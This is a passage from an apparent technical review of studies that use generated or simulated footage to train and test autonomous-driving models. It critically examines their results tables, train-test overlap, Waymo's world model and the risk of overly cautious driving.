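The test contained 99 labelled boxes, so the detector went from finding one to finding 69. The change is far too large to be chance, and the boxes appear to come from real footage, so the detector must have learned something that carries over to real images. However, the boxes may show far fewer than 99 trucks, because at ten frames per second a single truck could supply them all in ten seconds.

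Cheng and colleagues also do not say whether the test trucks appear in the clips used to tune the generator. With fewer than five clips available, some overlap seems quite likely. If so, the detector may have learned to recognise particular trucks. They could have tested this by training another detector on many copies of the same few real clips. If that detector had also found most of the test trucks, the generator would have added little.

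### Real events with invented side views

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded events and generates only the missing camera views. Many unusual events exist only as video from a single front camera, but driving systems often take several views as input. The method first estimates the car's path from the front video. A video model then uses this path, the estimated depth of the scene and the positions of the missing cameras to generate the side and rear views. The researchers trained this model on about 200,000 short clips, mostly from NVIDIA's public driving logs, with some from nuScenes and PandaSet.

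Language has a small role in the generator, which takes a text prompt alongside the video. The driving system under test, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, is a vision-language model that outputs a path to drive. It receives the real front view, an enlarged crop of that view and two side views.

Liu and colleagues tested it on 53 unusual events in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D, so it can render what the cameras would record if the car left its original path. The long-tail clips in the table are NVIDIA recordings of unusual events, and the Waymo clips come from WOD-E2E (section 3).

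| Extra training data | AlpaSim score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random drives and long-tail clips, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random drives and long-tail clips, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random drives, long-tail clips and Waymo clips, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.534 to 0.748, but about 85% of it came from the randomly chosen drives. The long-tail clips added the remaining 0.032 and reduced the collision rate from 11.1% to zero. These percentages fit about 18 cases, not 53, which would mean a drop from two collisions to none. If both versions were equally safe, two collisions would involve the same version about half the time.

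Training with generated side views worked almost as well as training with real ones, which is useful if a company has only dashcam video. It is unclear whether the details of the generated views mattered. On scenes new to the generator, their typical pixel error was 22–24% of the full brightness range, so they matched the real views only loosely. Most of the benefit may have come from the real front view and the recovered path. Training a version with blank side views would have tested this.

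Adding the Waymo clips improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in content between the Waymo and NVIDIA clips. Cones or temporary markings changed the route in 671 cases in the NVIDIA clips and 52 in the Waymo clips. A person directed traffic in 62 cases in the NVIDIA clips and none in the Waymo clips. The test intersections were more like the NVIDIA clips, so part of the benefit may depend on training and test events coming from similar sources.

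### Training in a simulator, testing on real recordings

*RoboTron-Sim* separates training and test data more clearly. Its simulated data came from CARLA and its test data from nuScenes, and the two shared little beyond the camera arrangement. It added 47,553 simulated samples to 28,130 real ones. The simulated set included 13 kinds of risky event, such as cut-ins and people crossing unexpectedly, and far more night driving, rain and turns than nuScenes.

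The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took. VAD is an older planner without a language model.

| Planner and training data | Night | Turns | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, real data | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| VAD, real and difficult simulated data | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| RoboTron-Sim, real data | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| RoboTron-Sim, real and ordinary simulated data | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
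| RoboTron-Sim, real and difficult simulated data | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The ordinary simulated data had the same mix of conditions as nuScenes, so the difference between the last two rows shows that choosing difficult scenes mattered, not just adding data. RoboTron-Sim's improvement was large partly because, without simulated data, it performed much worse than VAD.

VAD gained almost nothing from the same scenes, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that synthetic footage can fail to transfer. The team attributes this to the gap between simulated and real images. RoboTron-Sim is built on a language model, and its prompt names the city and says whether the images are simulated or real, which should help it distinguish CARLA's quirks from real traffic. In a separate comparison, labeling the images this way reduced the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 0.94%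 to 0.79%.

At night, training on the difficult scenes reduced that share from 2.71% to 1.56%. But the test only compares the planner's plan for the next three seconds with a recording, without letting the planner drive the car. The published breakdown covers night, turns and rain, none of which is a rare event.

Ranked by how separate the test was from the generator, the studies line up as follows:

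| Study | Test material | What the test shares with the generator | Rare or dangerous events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboTron-Sim* | Real nuScenes recordings | Camera layout | Few |
| Liu and colleagues | Reconstructed real events | Probably the source of the logs | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tree-hauling trucks | Possibly the same clips | Yes |
| Sheng and colleagues, recorded traffic | Replayed Waymo drives | Simulator and source of the logs | Few |
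| Zhang and colleagues | Scenes from five generators | Simulator, hazard types and a fifth of the scenes | Yes |
| Sheng and colleagues, generated tests | Altered Waymo drives | The generator itself | Yes |

The test most independent of the training data contains few rare events, and the tests on real rare events may share sources with that data. None of the six tests combines a clearly separate source with many rare events.

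### Waymo's world model

Waymo has far more driving data than these research groups, and it described its own generator in February. According to Waymo (2026), the company built the model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, and then trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so Waymo's version can generate scenes that its fleet has never recorded.

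Engineers can control the model by changing how the ego vehicle drives, rearranging the road and the other road users, or writing a prompt. Prompts are the most flexible of the three and can change the weather or create a whole scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck blocking the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the views that a Waymo car's sensors would record.

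Waymo says these simulations prepare its software for rare events before it encounters them on the road. The company publishes no measurements of how realistic the output is, no comparison of the software with and without this training, and no figures for how often the simulated events lead to failures. The lidar output is particularly hard to judge because there is presumably no lidar recording of a tornado to compare it with.

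Two months after Waymo showed the flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars drove into the San Antonio flood (section 1). The ability to generate a hazard is therefore poor evidence that the cars can handle it. Waymo has not said whether that car's software had trained on any simulated floods, so the incident doesn't show that such training fails.

In August, Waymo described a separate AI system, the Critic, that looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation. The company wrote that without it, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Using a separate system is a sensible precaution, but the published description includes no error rates.

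### Excessive caution and false alarms

Training on generated events also distorts exposure (section 8). If half the parked vans in the training data hide a pedestrian, a car may learn to crawl past every van, which would look like an improvement if collision rate were the only measure.

Sheng and colleagues measured speed and progress as well as crashes. Their cautious TD3-PID driver completed only 6% of its route on average and still crashed more often than plain TD3. CurricuVLM's driver was faster than TD3 and got further, so it did not avoid crashes by driving too cautiously. Its reward probably helped, because it gave ten points for reaching the destination and deducted only one for a collision. When GPT-4o analysed crashes in batches of 10 instead of 20, the driver became more cautious and made less progress.

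The other studies measured less. Zhang and colleagues' overall score, which includes route completion and smoothness, rose from 0.63 to 0.91 after training on ChatScene's scenes, so their driver was not simply standing still. They did not test the driver in ordinary traffic, and Liu and colleagues report results only for unusual events. RoboTron-Sim's plans for daytime driving became slightly more accurate, and their average error fell from 0.59 to 0.54 m.

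For M4World, the equivalent risk is that the detector mistakes roadside trees for trucks, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. The steady score on ordinary objects suggests that this was not common. However, Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the detector detected a tree-hauling truck where there was none, and a drive along tree-lined roads would test this better.
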